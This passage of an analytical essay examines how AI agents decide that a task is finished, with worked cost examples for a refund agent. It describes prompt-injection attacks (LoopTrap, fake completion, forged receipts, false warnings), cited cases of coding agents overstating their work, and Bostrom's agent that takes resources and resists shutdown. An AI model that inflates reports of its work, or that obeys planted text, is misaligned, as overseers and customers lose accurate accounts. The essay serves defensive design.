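Xu and colleagues then built LoopTrap, a program that tailors the attack to its target. It first gives the agent four trivial questions, with and without planted text, to find out which kinds of pressure prolong its work. It then writes an attack for the task, revises it after each failure and saves what works for reuse. LoopTrap made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and up to 25 times as many. It at least doubled the steps in 86.3% of agent-task pairs, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed strategy.

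The 86.3% figure overstates the danger of a single planted page. LoopTrap had up to 20 rounds per pairing, with as many as three attempts in each, and a pairing counted as a success if any round succeeded. It also analyzed the record of each failed run before trying again. A real attacker who couldn't see those records would have to rehearse on a similar agent first. Xu and colleagues write of "unbounded" loops, but they measured agents that ran longer than usual, which is expensive, rather than agents that never stopped.

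They also describe the victims as genuinely believing that the task is incomplete, but step counts can't establish this. An agent that takes 14 steps instead of six may believe it hasn't found the answer, or it may know the answer but have accepted a higher standard of checking or adopted the planted text as an extra task. Interrupting the agent and asking for its current answer would at least show whether it already had one.

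Thorough agents may be easier to delay. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which they found especially vulnerable to strategies that exploit a wish to refine or verify. Their figures support this for Claude but not for DeepSeek-R1. Two such strategies multiplied Claude's steps by 2.60 and 2.74, compared with an average of 1.95 across all ten strategies. For DeepSeek-R1, the two figures were 1.97 and 2.08, no higher than its average of 2.08. Still, a shop that responded to forged receipts by telling its agent to check everything thoroughly would give this attacker more opportunities to delay it. The results for mathematics suggest that a specific check with a definite answer, such as whether the bank lists the payment, would be safer than a general instruction to be careful.

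### When the operator is the deceiver

An agent's operators can also use false completion. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) proposes using the fake completion attack as a defense. After the suspect data, the operator's program adds a made-up reply to any instruction the data may contain, then repeats the user's real instruction. The model is meant to treat the attacker's task as done and go on to the user's.

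If the model accepts the made-up reply, the operator has deceived it by the traditional definition. This deception is hard to object to strongly, since no one with a legitimate interest is relying on the attacker's task being done. If the data contains no hidden instruction, the model mostly sees its real task twice.

An operator might be tempted to stop an agent's legitimate task by falsely telling it that the task is finished, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has to stay on to fetch the coffee. A robot that believes it has already delivered the coffee no longer has that reason to resist. The method could work even on a blindly committed agent. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, Castelfranchi expects some artificial agents to deceive for good reasons, for example by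 misinforming an unauthorised user to protect confidential data. An operator facing a runaway agent could claim a reason at least as good.

An agent deceived about completion will act on its false belief. If an operator makes a refund agent believe it has paid when it hasn't, the agent will tell the customer that the refund was paid, misleading someone the operator didn't set out to deceive. It may also record the payment in the shop's accounts.

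The method also damages the operator's credibility. If agents learn, from experience or training data, that operators fake completion, they have reason to doubt true reports too. They would then be more likely to continue after real success and harder to stop by honest means. The operator cannot avoid this by building an agent that accepts such reports without question, because a forger could then stop it just as easily.

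In most cases the operator can tell the agent the truth instead of deceiving it. An open-minded agent stops when it learns that the shop no longer wants the refund made, and it can then give the customer an accurate answer. Deception has a real advantage only with an agent that won't stop when told the truth and that nobody can switch off, which is a good reason not to build such an agent.

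## How sure an agent should be before it stops

A refund agent can guard against forged receipts by checking with the bank. But every check takes time, and attacks like LoopTrap exploit agents that are slow to accept that they have finished, so a designer must decide how much checking is enough. The commitment axioms are little help because they treat belief as all or nothing. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that always kept a little doubt could never drop the refund goal as achieved.

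Let p be the agent's probability that the customer has the money, so 1 − p is its probability that the refund is missing. An agent that uses probabilities can stop while it is still slightly unsure, provided that reducing the doubt further would take more effort than it is worth.

### The value of one more check

Suppose that stopping wrongly costs the shop L in staff time and lost custom, and that each check costs c. If the refund is missing, a check exposes this with probability d. Assume for now that checks never raise false alarms and that an agent that finds a refund missing can put it right for nothing. The agent's expected costs are:

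```
stop now:                (1 − p) × L
check once, then stop:   c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L
```

If it checks, it pays c for certain, but it loses L only if the refund is missing and the check fails to show it. Subtracting one line from the other gives the rule. The agent should check once more if

```
(1 − p) × d × L > c
```

The left-hand side is the value of the check. As with deliberation in Tileworld, the agent should check only when the expected benefit outweighs the resources the check uses.

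Suppose L is $50, c is $1 and d is 0.9, and 20 out of 100 refunds are missing when the agent first thinks it has finished. A check exposes 18 of them, which leaves 2 missing among the 82 that pass, or 2.4%. On average, a second independent check exposes 1.8 of those 2, and each later one exposes 90% of the missing refunds that remain.

| Checks passed so far | Chance that the refund is missing | Value of the next check | Decision |
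|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | $9.00 | Check |
| **1** | 2.4% | $1.10 | Check |
| **2** | 0.25% | $0.11 | Stop |

With these numbers, the agent stops once the chance of a missing refund is below c ÷ (d × L), or about 2.2%. It needs to look only one check ahead. Each pass lowers the value of the next check, so if the next one isn't worth running, no later one will be.

The first check is worth $9 only because the agent acts on the result. Suppose the agent will stop whatever the bank replies. Before it checks, the expected loss is $10, from a 20% chance of losing $50. If it checks, there is an 18% chance that the bank reports the refund missing and the shop loses the $50 anyway, which contributes $9. There is an 82% chance that the check passes, and then a 2.4% chance of the same loss, which contributes $1. The expected loss is still $10, and the agent has spent $1 on the check.

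Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this principle to agents that act on facts they stored in earlier sessions. In one example, an agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, because a mistake would lose more even though the memory is equally reliable. They also point out that an agent with several kinds of check may need to look more than one check ahead, since two results together may change its decision when neither would alone.

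### Forgeries that always pass

Suppose the agent checks by asking the payment company's system whether the refund went through, and in half of the missing cases a forger controls the reply. Forged replies always pass the check. Out of 100 refunds, 80 have gone through, 10 are missing because of ordinary faults, and 10 are missing but reported as complete by a forged reply. The check catches 9 of the ordinary faults. Of the 91 refunds that pass, 11 are missing, so a refund that passes has a 12% chance of being missing, compared with 2.4% without forgery.

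That is far too high for the agent to stop, but the value of the next check depends on which evidence channel, or route for learning whether its goal is achieved, the agent uses. It could use the same channel again or check the bank's ledger, which the forger cannot alter and which reveals 90% of missing refunds of either kind.

| Next check | Missing refunds it would expose, out of 11 | Value |
|---|---|---|
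| **The same status query** | 0.9 | $0.49 |
| **The bank's ledger** | 9.9 | $5.44 |

Checking the ledger is worth more than five times its cost, while repeating the status query costs more than it is worth. If the ledger also shows the payment, the chance that the refund is missing falls to 1.4% and the agent can stop. Repeating the status query would never bring that chance below 11%, because the 10 forgeries among the 90 refunds that passed would keep passing.

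An agent unaware of the forgeries would do worse still. It would follow the earlier table, send the query twice, and conclude that the chance of a missing refund was 0.25%. The true chance would be 11.2%, about 45 times as high.

The order of the checks matters too. If the agent checks the ledger first, one pass brings the chance down to 2.4%, and the status query is then worth only $0.55. The agent should stop after that single check unless it has another independent channel.

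Several channels may all depend on the same source, so their number doesn't establish that they are independent. If the bank's ledger copied its entries from the payment company, the forger's false status would appear in both. A colleague's note that the refund has gone through adds no evidence if the colleague read the same forged email. The figure of 0.9 for the ledger is an assumption about what the forger can reach, and it may stop being true once the forger learns that the agent checks the ledger.

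Suppose the agent has no independent channel and can check only with the status query, but a member of staff can settle any case for $3. Even if the query reported success, stopping would carry an expected loss of about $6, so the agent would hand the case over anyway. The query could save the $3 only in the 9% of cases where it exposed a fault that the agent could fix itself, so it is worth $0.27. The agent should hand the case over without checking. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result about stored facts. As the stakes rise, an agent with an imperfect check may go from acting at once, to checking first, to declining without a check.

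A test of this approach used simulated tasks in which some of the agents' stored facts had gone out of date. Agents that ran every available check still had a harmful-action rate of 24%, presumably because some facts had no reliable check. Agents that chose checks by their value and could decline to act took no harmful actions. A fixed policy with the same information also resulted in none, but its checks used 50% more resources. The agents that chose their checks were safer partly because they acted less often, in 44% of cases compared with 63% for those that ran every check.

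### How independent real checks are

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves a general version of the forgery result for a chain of checks in which an answer must pass every one. If a fraction s of wrong answers always pass, no number of checks can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by more than 1/s. In the refund example, s is one half, so the odds can at most double, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. Odds of 8 to 1 leave an 11% chance that the refund is missing, the same limit that the repeated query could not get below.

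If some errors are harder to catch than others, those are more likely to survive the early checks, so later checks catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This happens even if no error passes every time. In an example from Han, half the answers are initially wrong, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checks were independent, the figure would be 0.24%, about a twentieth of that.

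Measured correlations can be higher. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) looks at a program that graded a small language model's answers, eight to each question. The grader's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent samples:

```
effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)
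                 = 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)
                 ≈ 1.7
```

The figure comes from eight different answers, not eight checks of one answer, so it does not apply directly to the refund agent. It does show how soon repetition stops helping when there is a moderate correlation.

Majority voting can also fail when verifiers' errors are correlated. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports simulations in which a single verdict had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers) of 66%. A majority vote of five raised this to 77% when the errors were independent, but lowered it to 65% when the errors were adversarially aligned so that the verdicts tended to be wrong together.

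A different model may offer some independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the second model may simply have been a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Adding a review by a lightweight model from another developer was no better than adding a second review by Claude.

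For the refund agent, asking a second model, even an excellent one, is a poor substitute for checking the ledger. If both models read the same forged status message, they will make the same error even if their developers trained them very differently.

### False alarms and harmful repairs

The checking rule assumed no false alarms and free repair, and refunds offer neither. If the bank's ledger is a day behind, a real refund may look missing, and an agent that "repairs" it pays the customer twice. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when the refund has gone through, and D the cost of a needless repair. An agent that acts on every alarm should check once more only if

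```
(1 − p) × d × L  −  p × f × D  >  c
```

Suppose f is 5% and D is the $60 that the customer would receive a second time. The first check is now worth $6.60, instead of the $9 it was worth in the original example without forgeries. If that check passes, the chance that the refund is missing is 2.6%, and the next check has a value of −$1.77, so it would do harm even if it were free.

An alarm at that point would probably be false, because the chance that the refund was really missing would be only 32%. The agent would do better to ignore the alarm than to pay again, which would make the check useless. The alarm would be useful only if it led the agent to a cheaper response than paying, such as asking the customer.

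Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study the same problem in language-model agents that repeatedly check and revise their own work. Let b be the probability that the current version is right, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong version, and β the chance that it spoils a right one. Then:

```
gain from one more revision = (1 − b) × α − b × β
stop revising when b ≥ α ÷ (α + β)
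```

If revisions fix half of the wrong versions and spoil a tenth of the right ones, the agent should stop once it is 83% sure its current version is right. If they instead spoil six in ten of the right ones, it should stop at 45%. Wu and colleagues measured such thresholds in different settings and found values from 29% to 95%.

Forced revision can make a model's answers much worse. In a stress test with mismatched prompts, a small model first answered 70% of maths problems correctly, but only 11.6% after five compulsory rounds of revision. With the stopping rule, it averaged less than one round and finished at 72.2%. That is not significantly better than keeping its first answers, so the rule helped mainly by preventing bad revisions. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised the score from 74% to 87.5%.

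Even with a checker that was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, five compulsory rounds of revision reduced accuracy on another set of answers from 73% to 10%, because the revisions themselves made the answers worse.

### Stopping as an action

Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons based one of their reconsideration policies on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, and its policy selects an action for each belief state. The same policy covers both checking and stopping, because a check is an action like any other. Asking the bank, for example, is an action that changes the agent's beliefs much more than it changes the world.

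Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with an agent that faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

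After hearing the tiger once, the agent is 85% sure where it is. Opening the other door would then have an expected value of −6.5 points (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100), so the agent should listen again. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97% sure. If each listen is only 65% accurate, it needs a margin of five, which makes it about 96% sure. The agent has to be almost as sure with the worse sensor, but it has to listen more to get there.

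In the puzzle, listening errors are independent of each other. But someone who hid a loudspeaker behind the safe door could make the agent hear a tiger there repeatedly, until it was very confident and opened the door with the real tiger behind it.

*Quantum POMDPs* defines a kind of POMDP with a goal state, in which the agent receives a special observation indicating that it has reached the goal. An agent in such a model cannot falsely believe that it has finished, because the observation in effect guarantees what Cohen and Levesque's competence premise assumes. The refund agent receives no such observation, and a forged receipt imitates one.

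*Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination* (Hansen, 2007) considers problems of no fixed length that end when the agent takes an action to end them. This suits the refund better, since the agent has to decide to stop without being told that it has succeeded. *Grasping POMDPs* (Hsiao, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez) gives a simple example in which a one-fingered robot has to place its fingertip on top of a block, using touch sensors that may be unreliable. One of its actions, "lift", can simply mean declaring success, which ends the trial. The robot gains 10 points if its finger is in place when it declares success and loses 10 if it is not. It also loses a point for every step.

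A wrong declaration is therefore 20 points worse than a right one. If the robot could check its position with a d of 0.9 and correct it without using any moves, it would declare success under the checking rule once it was about 94% sure. In practice, correction takes moves, and the planner accounts for them. When the sensors and movements are noisy, the best policy first sends the robot all the way to the left, so that it has a better idea of where it is before it tries to reach the block.

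This approach can also describe the older BDI agents. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows that a BDI agent's plans agree with an optimal policy if the agent always chooses the intentions and plans with the highest expected value. Under partial observation, the paper replaces states of the world with probability distributions over them. A release condition could then be the set of these distributions for which stopping is the best action, instead of the single belief that the refund is complete.

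However, choosing optimally takes a lot of computation, which the BDI approach was meant to avoid. *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner* (Rens, 2010) proposes a compromise in which a BDI component selects and abandons goals while a POMDP planner determines how to pursue them.

### An agent that never stops checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the opposite worry, about an agent that is never sure enough. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, becoming more certain that there are ten always serves its goal better than stopping. A powerful agent like this might take over resources that people need and use them to build ever better ways of counting.

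In the checking rule, c is zero for this agent. Any remaining doubt then makes (1 − p) × d × L greater than c, so the agent always checks again. Counting may use a lot of electricity, but the agent values only paperclips, so it loses nothing by using electricity it does not need to make them. Doubt alone does not lead to endless checking. The refund agent is never certain either, but it stops after two checks because they cost $1 each.

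Charging the agent for each check, even a small amount, limits how much it checks when the checks are independent. If a wrong stop cost $5 million instead of $50, the refund agent would need only seven checks, because each pass cuts the remaining doubt about tenfold. But the supply of independent checks is limited. With the forgeries, one pass on the status query leaves a 12% chance that the refund is missing, and with $5 million at stake, a new independent channel would be worth about $544,000. An agent that knows its usual evidence may be forged therefore has a reason to spend heavily on other evidence.

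The penalty must also cover everything people want the agent to conserve. If the shop penalizes bank queries but not phone calls, the agent may call the customer every hour. When the task is a refund, the shop can notice this and add a penalty for calls. For an agent with Bostrom's kind of power, listing in advance everything it should conserve may be nearly as hard as giving it the right goals.

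A designer might instead tell the agent to stop once it reaches a set level of confidence, say 98%. This rule is easier to write down and doesn't require a price for each check, but the right level depends on the stakes, as with the shipping address, and on how risky repairs are. The agent may also be unable to reach that level. If the status query is its only channel and it knows about the forgeries, it can never be more than 89% sure, so it will keep checking forever. If it doesn't know about them, it will pass 98% after two queries and stop when it shouldn't. The cost-based rule works better when the agent knows about the forgeries, because it stops repeating the query once the query is worth only $0.49.

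It also matters whether 98% is a rule that ends the run or part of the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is only to be 98% sure can achieve it by accepting a forged receipt, much as in Herzig and Longin's definition. If the goal is to be 98% sure on good evidence, a maximiser can doubt whether its evidence is good and start checking again. A rule in the surrounding program avoids this regress because the agent gains nothing by becoming more certain that it has obeyed the rule.

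Setting a fixed time for the goal also removes the incentive to keep checking. If the goal is to have ten paperclips at noon, nothing the agent learns after noon can change how many there were, so further checks have no value to it. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" would not have this effect, because it sets no time after which a missing paperclip no longer matters.

Setting a deadline does not limit the resources an agent uses before then, so deadlines work best when they are short and the agent has few resources. A forger who knows the deadline also knows exactly how long a deception has to last. Deadlines also suit some tasks poorly. The shop can give its agent until noon to make the refund, but a customer still waiting for $60 at one o'clock needs the money as much as before.

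## Designing policies that recover from a false belief of completion

The refund agent will sometimes stop with a customer unpaid, however well it checks. When forgers controlled some status messages, 1.4% of the refunds that passed checks against both the status query and the bank's ledger were still missing. At 200 completed refunds a day, that would leave nearly three customers unpaid each day.

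A reconsideration policy reviews the intentions an agent still has, so it would miss the refund, which the agent dropped when it falsely came to believe the refund was complete. This is an inference from how the theories of reconsideration define review, not a claim found in any of them.

In *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012) consider an agent that intends to buy a laptop and a printer but cannot afford both. When such an agent revises by dropping intentions, it looks for a subset of its current intentions that would succeed in as many circumstances as possible, and among those subsets it prefers the largest. If the refund is not among the agent's current intentions, no revision of this kind can bring it back.

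To recover, the agent has to lose its false belief and still have a reason to adopt the goal again. Suppose it reads a bank statement that shows no payment, but the instruction to refund the coat has dropped out of its memory. It now knows that a customer is $60 short, but none of its goals gives it a reason to send the money. If it instead still has the goal of settling every complaint but also still believes it made the payment, it sees nothing left to do.

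A cautious agent, which replans after every step, sometimes meets both conditions on its own. If a false signal makes a Tileworld agent believe that a hole has vanished, the agent reads the grid again one step later. It sees the hole once the signal ends, and it can choose that hole again because its goal is still to score points. A refund agent that replans from an accurate list of unpaid returns can recover in the same way.

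Frequent replanning does not help, however, if the list contains the agent's own entry "refunded", because each new plan starts from the same error. It also fails if the agent has discarded the only instruction that called for the refund. A language-model agent whose run has ended does not replan at all, no matter how cautious it was while running.

### Proof from the state of the system

The easiest improvement is to stop treating the agent's own report as proof that it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false claims in such reports, of which 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request its user had asked about tracked a different branch, so the agent had not delivered the work. Passing the tests did not show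 that the changes had reached that pull request.

A state check looks for the goal condition itself in the system's records. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, compared the two kinds of proof on a simulated task of approving a new supplier. Both versions of the agent had the same six-item plan and made the same six claims of completion, one of which lacked the required evidence. The version that accepted its own claims closed the case. The other ran under a program called MATRIX, which compares the evidence for each claim with a written definition of done, and MATRIX kept the sixth item open.

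*When May an Agent Stop?* proposes a stricter form, in which an agent may return "complete" only with a certificate that ties each required claim to a recorded tool result. A fixed program then checks that the result exists, that the tool call succeeded, and that it concerns the right item and date. The program also recomputes any figure the agent derived from the result. The item check would catch the clerk's report of a $60 payment, which was true but misleading because the payment was for a hat.

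In 66 runs that started from an unfinished task, agents with the certificate never stopped without support for their answer, compared with 40 times under an existing completion controller and 18 under a language model that read the whole record. The language model also refused to accept 21 of 66 finished tasks, while the certificate refused none. The certificate added about one decision turn and a quarter of a cent to each run. The tasks were synthetic and most of the planted faults were ones the certificate was designed to catch, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

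The certificate shows only that the record supports the claim. If a forger can write to the record, a certificate that cites the forged entry passes every test.

State checks can also reject finished work. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, uses code to inspect the final state of each service. A review estimated that, before corrections, this code wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts. Salas's rule about which documents a case must contain did much worse. On cases prepared by a separate process, it at first blocked every complete case as well as every incomplete one.

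Each wrongful rejection could lead the shop to pay a second $60. Many payment systems offer an idempotency key, a label that lets the system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) has the agent keep the same key for every attempt at an operation, and defines the goal as the effect being present exactly once. The paper also notes that an extra action can break such a rule even if a later repair makes the records look right. For example, if the shop pays twice and then recovers $60, it has still taken money back from a customer.

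### A verifier that does not read the agent's account

An agent's confident closing message can sway a language-model judge, so one response is to withhold the agent's account from the judge. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for operating computers, the agent's call to "finish" starts a separate verifier that receives the user's task and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons for stopping. The verifier has to find the file or database named in the task, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. After a rejection, the agent goes back to fix the gap, at most three times.

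Without that limit, a verifier could keep rejecting work and keep an agent running as long as a LoopTrap attack does. With it, the designer has to decide what happens after the third rejection, since accepting the work anyway would defeat the purpose of verifying it.

In *StructAgent* (2026), such a gate caught a false claim of completion on a long table-filling task. The agent had to enter the host city for 21 conferences but claimed to be done after eight. An auditor rechecked the cells, kept the task open and accepted it only when all 21 were there. This is a single illustrative case, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) offers broader evidence. Its verifier turns a run into a list of claims, tests each one and keeps the results. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best competing language-model judge. Placed in the loop of a working agent, it raised that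 agent's success on three benchmarks. However, it uses six language-model roles, which is a lot for a task as small as a $60 refund.

The verifier must also test the right condition. *Task-State Governance* (2026) requires visible evidence that the agent made the intended change, so that an agent cannot get credit for a state that already existed. This requirement is sensible for editing a setting but would be harmful for a refund. If a colleague had already paid the customer, the verifier would find no change by the agent and send the agent back to pay again. The refund verifier should check whether the shop has refunded this order, regardless of who issued the refund. The paper also requires the verifier to confirm that protected fields have not changed. That check is useful for refunds because it would reveal an agent that had refunded the coat but also cancelled the customer's other order.

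Like any second check, the verifier has to read a record that the forger cannot alter. The shop would need to give the verifier access to the bank's ledger and ensure that neither the agent nor the payment company could write to that ledger.

### Completion as a provisional status

The remedies so far make false completion beliefs rarer, but they don't help the agent recover from the ones that remain. To allow recovery, the shop can have the agent mark a refund "provisionally complete" and stop working on it without deleting the goal. The record has to list the events that reopen the goal, such as a returned payment, a customer complaint, or the discovery that a source of evidence was false.

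This preserves the reason for the goal using fewer resources than a permanent maintenance goal. A shop that makes 200 refunds a day and keeps each record provisional for ten days has 2,000 provisional records at any time, compared with 73,000 if it kept each one provisional for a year. However, if an error surfaces on the eleventh day, the shop no longer has a provisional record of that refund.

Because a language-model agent may not be running when the bank returns a payment, the surrounding program has to listen for the event, record it, and start the agent again. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, likewise concludes from BDI theory that a generative model may propose plans, but explicit rules in the architecture should govern when the agent commits to one and what makes it reconsider.

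The agent also needs to be able to recover the evidence behind its belief that the work was complete. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a system that passes a compact summary from one stretch of work to the next and links each item to the original observations. When the controlling program detects a failure or the model retracts a fact, the system reopens the completed work and can restore the observations behind it. For example, a summary might contain only "refund confirmed", while the restored observations would show that the confirmation was an email.

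Reopening should lead to a new check before it leads to a payment. Otherwise any customer could collect a second $60 by complaining.

### Recording what the belief rests on

A complaint reopens one case, but if the shop discovers that an address has been sending forged receipts, it needs to find every case that relied on them. Truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, record the justification for each belief and withdraw the belief when its justification fails. Suppose 30 of yesterday's completed refunds relied on receipts from that address, and the bank's ledger independently confirms 18. The system keeps those 18 closed and reopens the other 12.

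This also avoids the difficulty in Cariani's model, where an agent once certain of a payment could never become less certain. The program removes the belief along with its support, so the agent does not have to weigh the bad news against its certainty.

Salas tested how much work an agent saves by following recorded dependencies. After a policy change, an agent that repeated everything re-executed 18 tasks over three runs, while one that followed the dependencies re-executed three tasks. Both ended with up-to-date results, so following the dependencies reduced work but did not improve accuracy.

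Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, apply the idea to agents that research a question on the web. Their program represents sources, evidence, claims and drafts as a graph. Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model predicts how hard the acceptance would be to reverse, and a gate blocks it if the risk is too high. If the agent accepts a claim and strong contrary evidence arrives later, the program withdraws the claim and marks the plans and drafts that depend on it as stale. It calculates belief in a claim as follows:

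```
support       = sum of (weight × source reliability) for evidence in favour
contradiction = the same sum for evidence against
belief        = σ(starting value + support − contradiction)

Withdraw the claim if belief < 0.5 and at least one contrary item has
reliability ≥ 0.75 and weight ≥ 0.6.
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. If the starting value is zero, a receipt with weight 0.9 and reliability 0.8 raises it to 0.72. A contrary bank record with weight 0.9 and reliability 0.95 then subtracts 0.855, leaving −0.135. Belief falls to σ(−0.135), or about 0.47, and the program reopens the refund.

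But suppose the shop gives customer complaints a reliability of 0.6. Three complaints would lower belief in the claim to 0.29, yet the claim would still stand because no single complaint reaches the 0.75 threshold. The threshold stops unreliable sources from overturning good evidence, but it also lets a deceived agent ignore a customer indefinitely. It would be better for a complaint to trigger a check of the ledger, whose entry can overturn the belief.

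Abaskohi and colleagues report that the full system reduced premature commitments, meaning accepted claims that later evidence overturned, from 31.7% to 13.1% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Nearly all of the reduction came from the gate, which lowered the rate to 14.5% on its own, while withdrawal alone left it at 31.2%. But this measure understates the benefit of withdrawal, because it counts a claim as premature even if the program later withdraws it. The quality of the final reports is a better test. On one of the two benchmarks, withdrawal improved the reports a little, though less than the gate did. The agent reported 16.5% of the expected findings with neither component, 17.8% with withdrawal alone, 19.0% with the gate alone, and 19.6% with both.

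DeepRewind also made the agent more resistant to planted evidence. When the researchers gave the agent false early support for a claim, the ordinary agent avoided adopting the claim without independent confirmation in 44% of runs, compared with 72% for the agent with DeepRewind. This is the closest test to a forged receipt, and the agent with DeepRewind still accepted the false evidence in 28% of runs. The system also took 14% longer and relies on a language model to build the graph. If the graph omits a dependency, the agent keeps the belief even after losing the support for it.

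### An honest way to fail

An agent that can neither finish a refund nor keep trying needs a status for that outcome, such as "unconfirmed, passed to staff". In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies of failures in language-model agents and sorted the failures into 36 types, including "Stopping Too Early". They found that existing methods gave little support for escalating a problem in an orderly way when the first repair failed. Nowaczyk illustrates a good exit with an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. If a check fails, the agent takes no action on the vehicle, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person at once.

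Permission to stop makes agents more likely to stop when they should, but less likely to continue when they should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses in which a failed prerequisite sometimes means the agent should stop. When the brief accepted a justified stop as completion, GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79% of the cases that called for it, up from 23%. Its rate of continuing when it should fell from 82% to 67%.

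Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often stopping is right. If x is the share of tasks the agent should stop, and both kinds of error are equally bad, then

```
gain = x × (0.79 − 0.23) − (1 − x) × (0.82 − 0.67)
```

This is positive only when x is above about 21%. If 5% of refunds were impossible, the permission would lower the agent's overall accuracy from 79% to 68%. A shop might still want the permission, because handing a feasible refund to staff costs a few dollars, much less than telling an unpaid customer that the money is coming.

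Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 agents tested stopped correctly less than half the time, so pressure to finish cannot fully explain their failures. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that searched a failing source. When the models were told they could answer without evidence, one stopped sooner, but the timing of its stops did not match how useless the results were. Leaving the source did follow the evidence when the runtime disabled it after the agent had judged five results useless. Designers should therefore build such a limit into the program as well as giving permission to stop in the prompt.

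An agent that reaches the limit must not conclude from a failed check that the goal is impossible. *When May an Agent Stop?* separates "stuck" from "complete" and "continue" because a missing certificate doesn't show that the work is finished or that it can't be finished.

An attacker can also exploit an exit by tricking the agent into taking it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) gave agents false warnings about their tasks, and GPT-5.4 abandoned 27% of the tasks even though truthful labels showed where the warnings came from. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash abandoned none. If the refund agent's exit leads to a person, a false warning takes up some of the shop's staff time, but if it leads to a closed case, the forger succeeds.

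### When the user changes the task

An agent can correctly believe it has finished something without realizing that the user now wants something different. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users add, correct or withdraw requirements while agents worked through 165 tasks on websites. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland. A successful agent changed the starting point and had the site recalculate both routes. An unsuccessful one took in the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

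Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models tested (all now old), completed about 55% of the tasks in which the user added a requirement. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the change. Interruptions rarely made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed (one to five of 165 tasks for each model). But the messages arrived 60% of the way through a run, while the agent was still working, so the results don't measure how well agents reopen a task they have already declared finished.

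Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, asks what an agent should do with the parts of a task it has already completed. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user says "I'd rather be near the airport", the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it ran on the wrong list of hotels. A language model asked only about the rating filter keeps it, because the user has said nothing about ratings.

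Chowdhury proves that this limit comes from missing information. The earlier step can survive the change in one case and not in another, while the later step, viewed alone, looks the same in both. Any fixed rule that sees only the later step must give the same answer in both cases, so it either throws away a good result in the first or reuses a stale one in the second.

The alternative is to ask the model a single question, what the user has changed, and let an ordinary program trace the consequences through recorded dependencies. On 188 artificial plans, the share of possible savings that each method recovered, compared with starting again, was:

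| Model | Judges each step alone | Judges each step, knowing what happened to earlier ones | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 4% | 15% | 100% |

On a travel-planning benchmark, a policy given correct labels cost 43% less than restarting. Classifying the change once achieved 90% of that saving when users were indirect. However, the users' messages were all artificial, and the method needs a complete record of what each step relied on.

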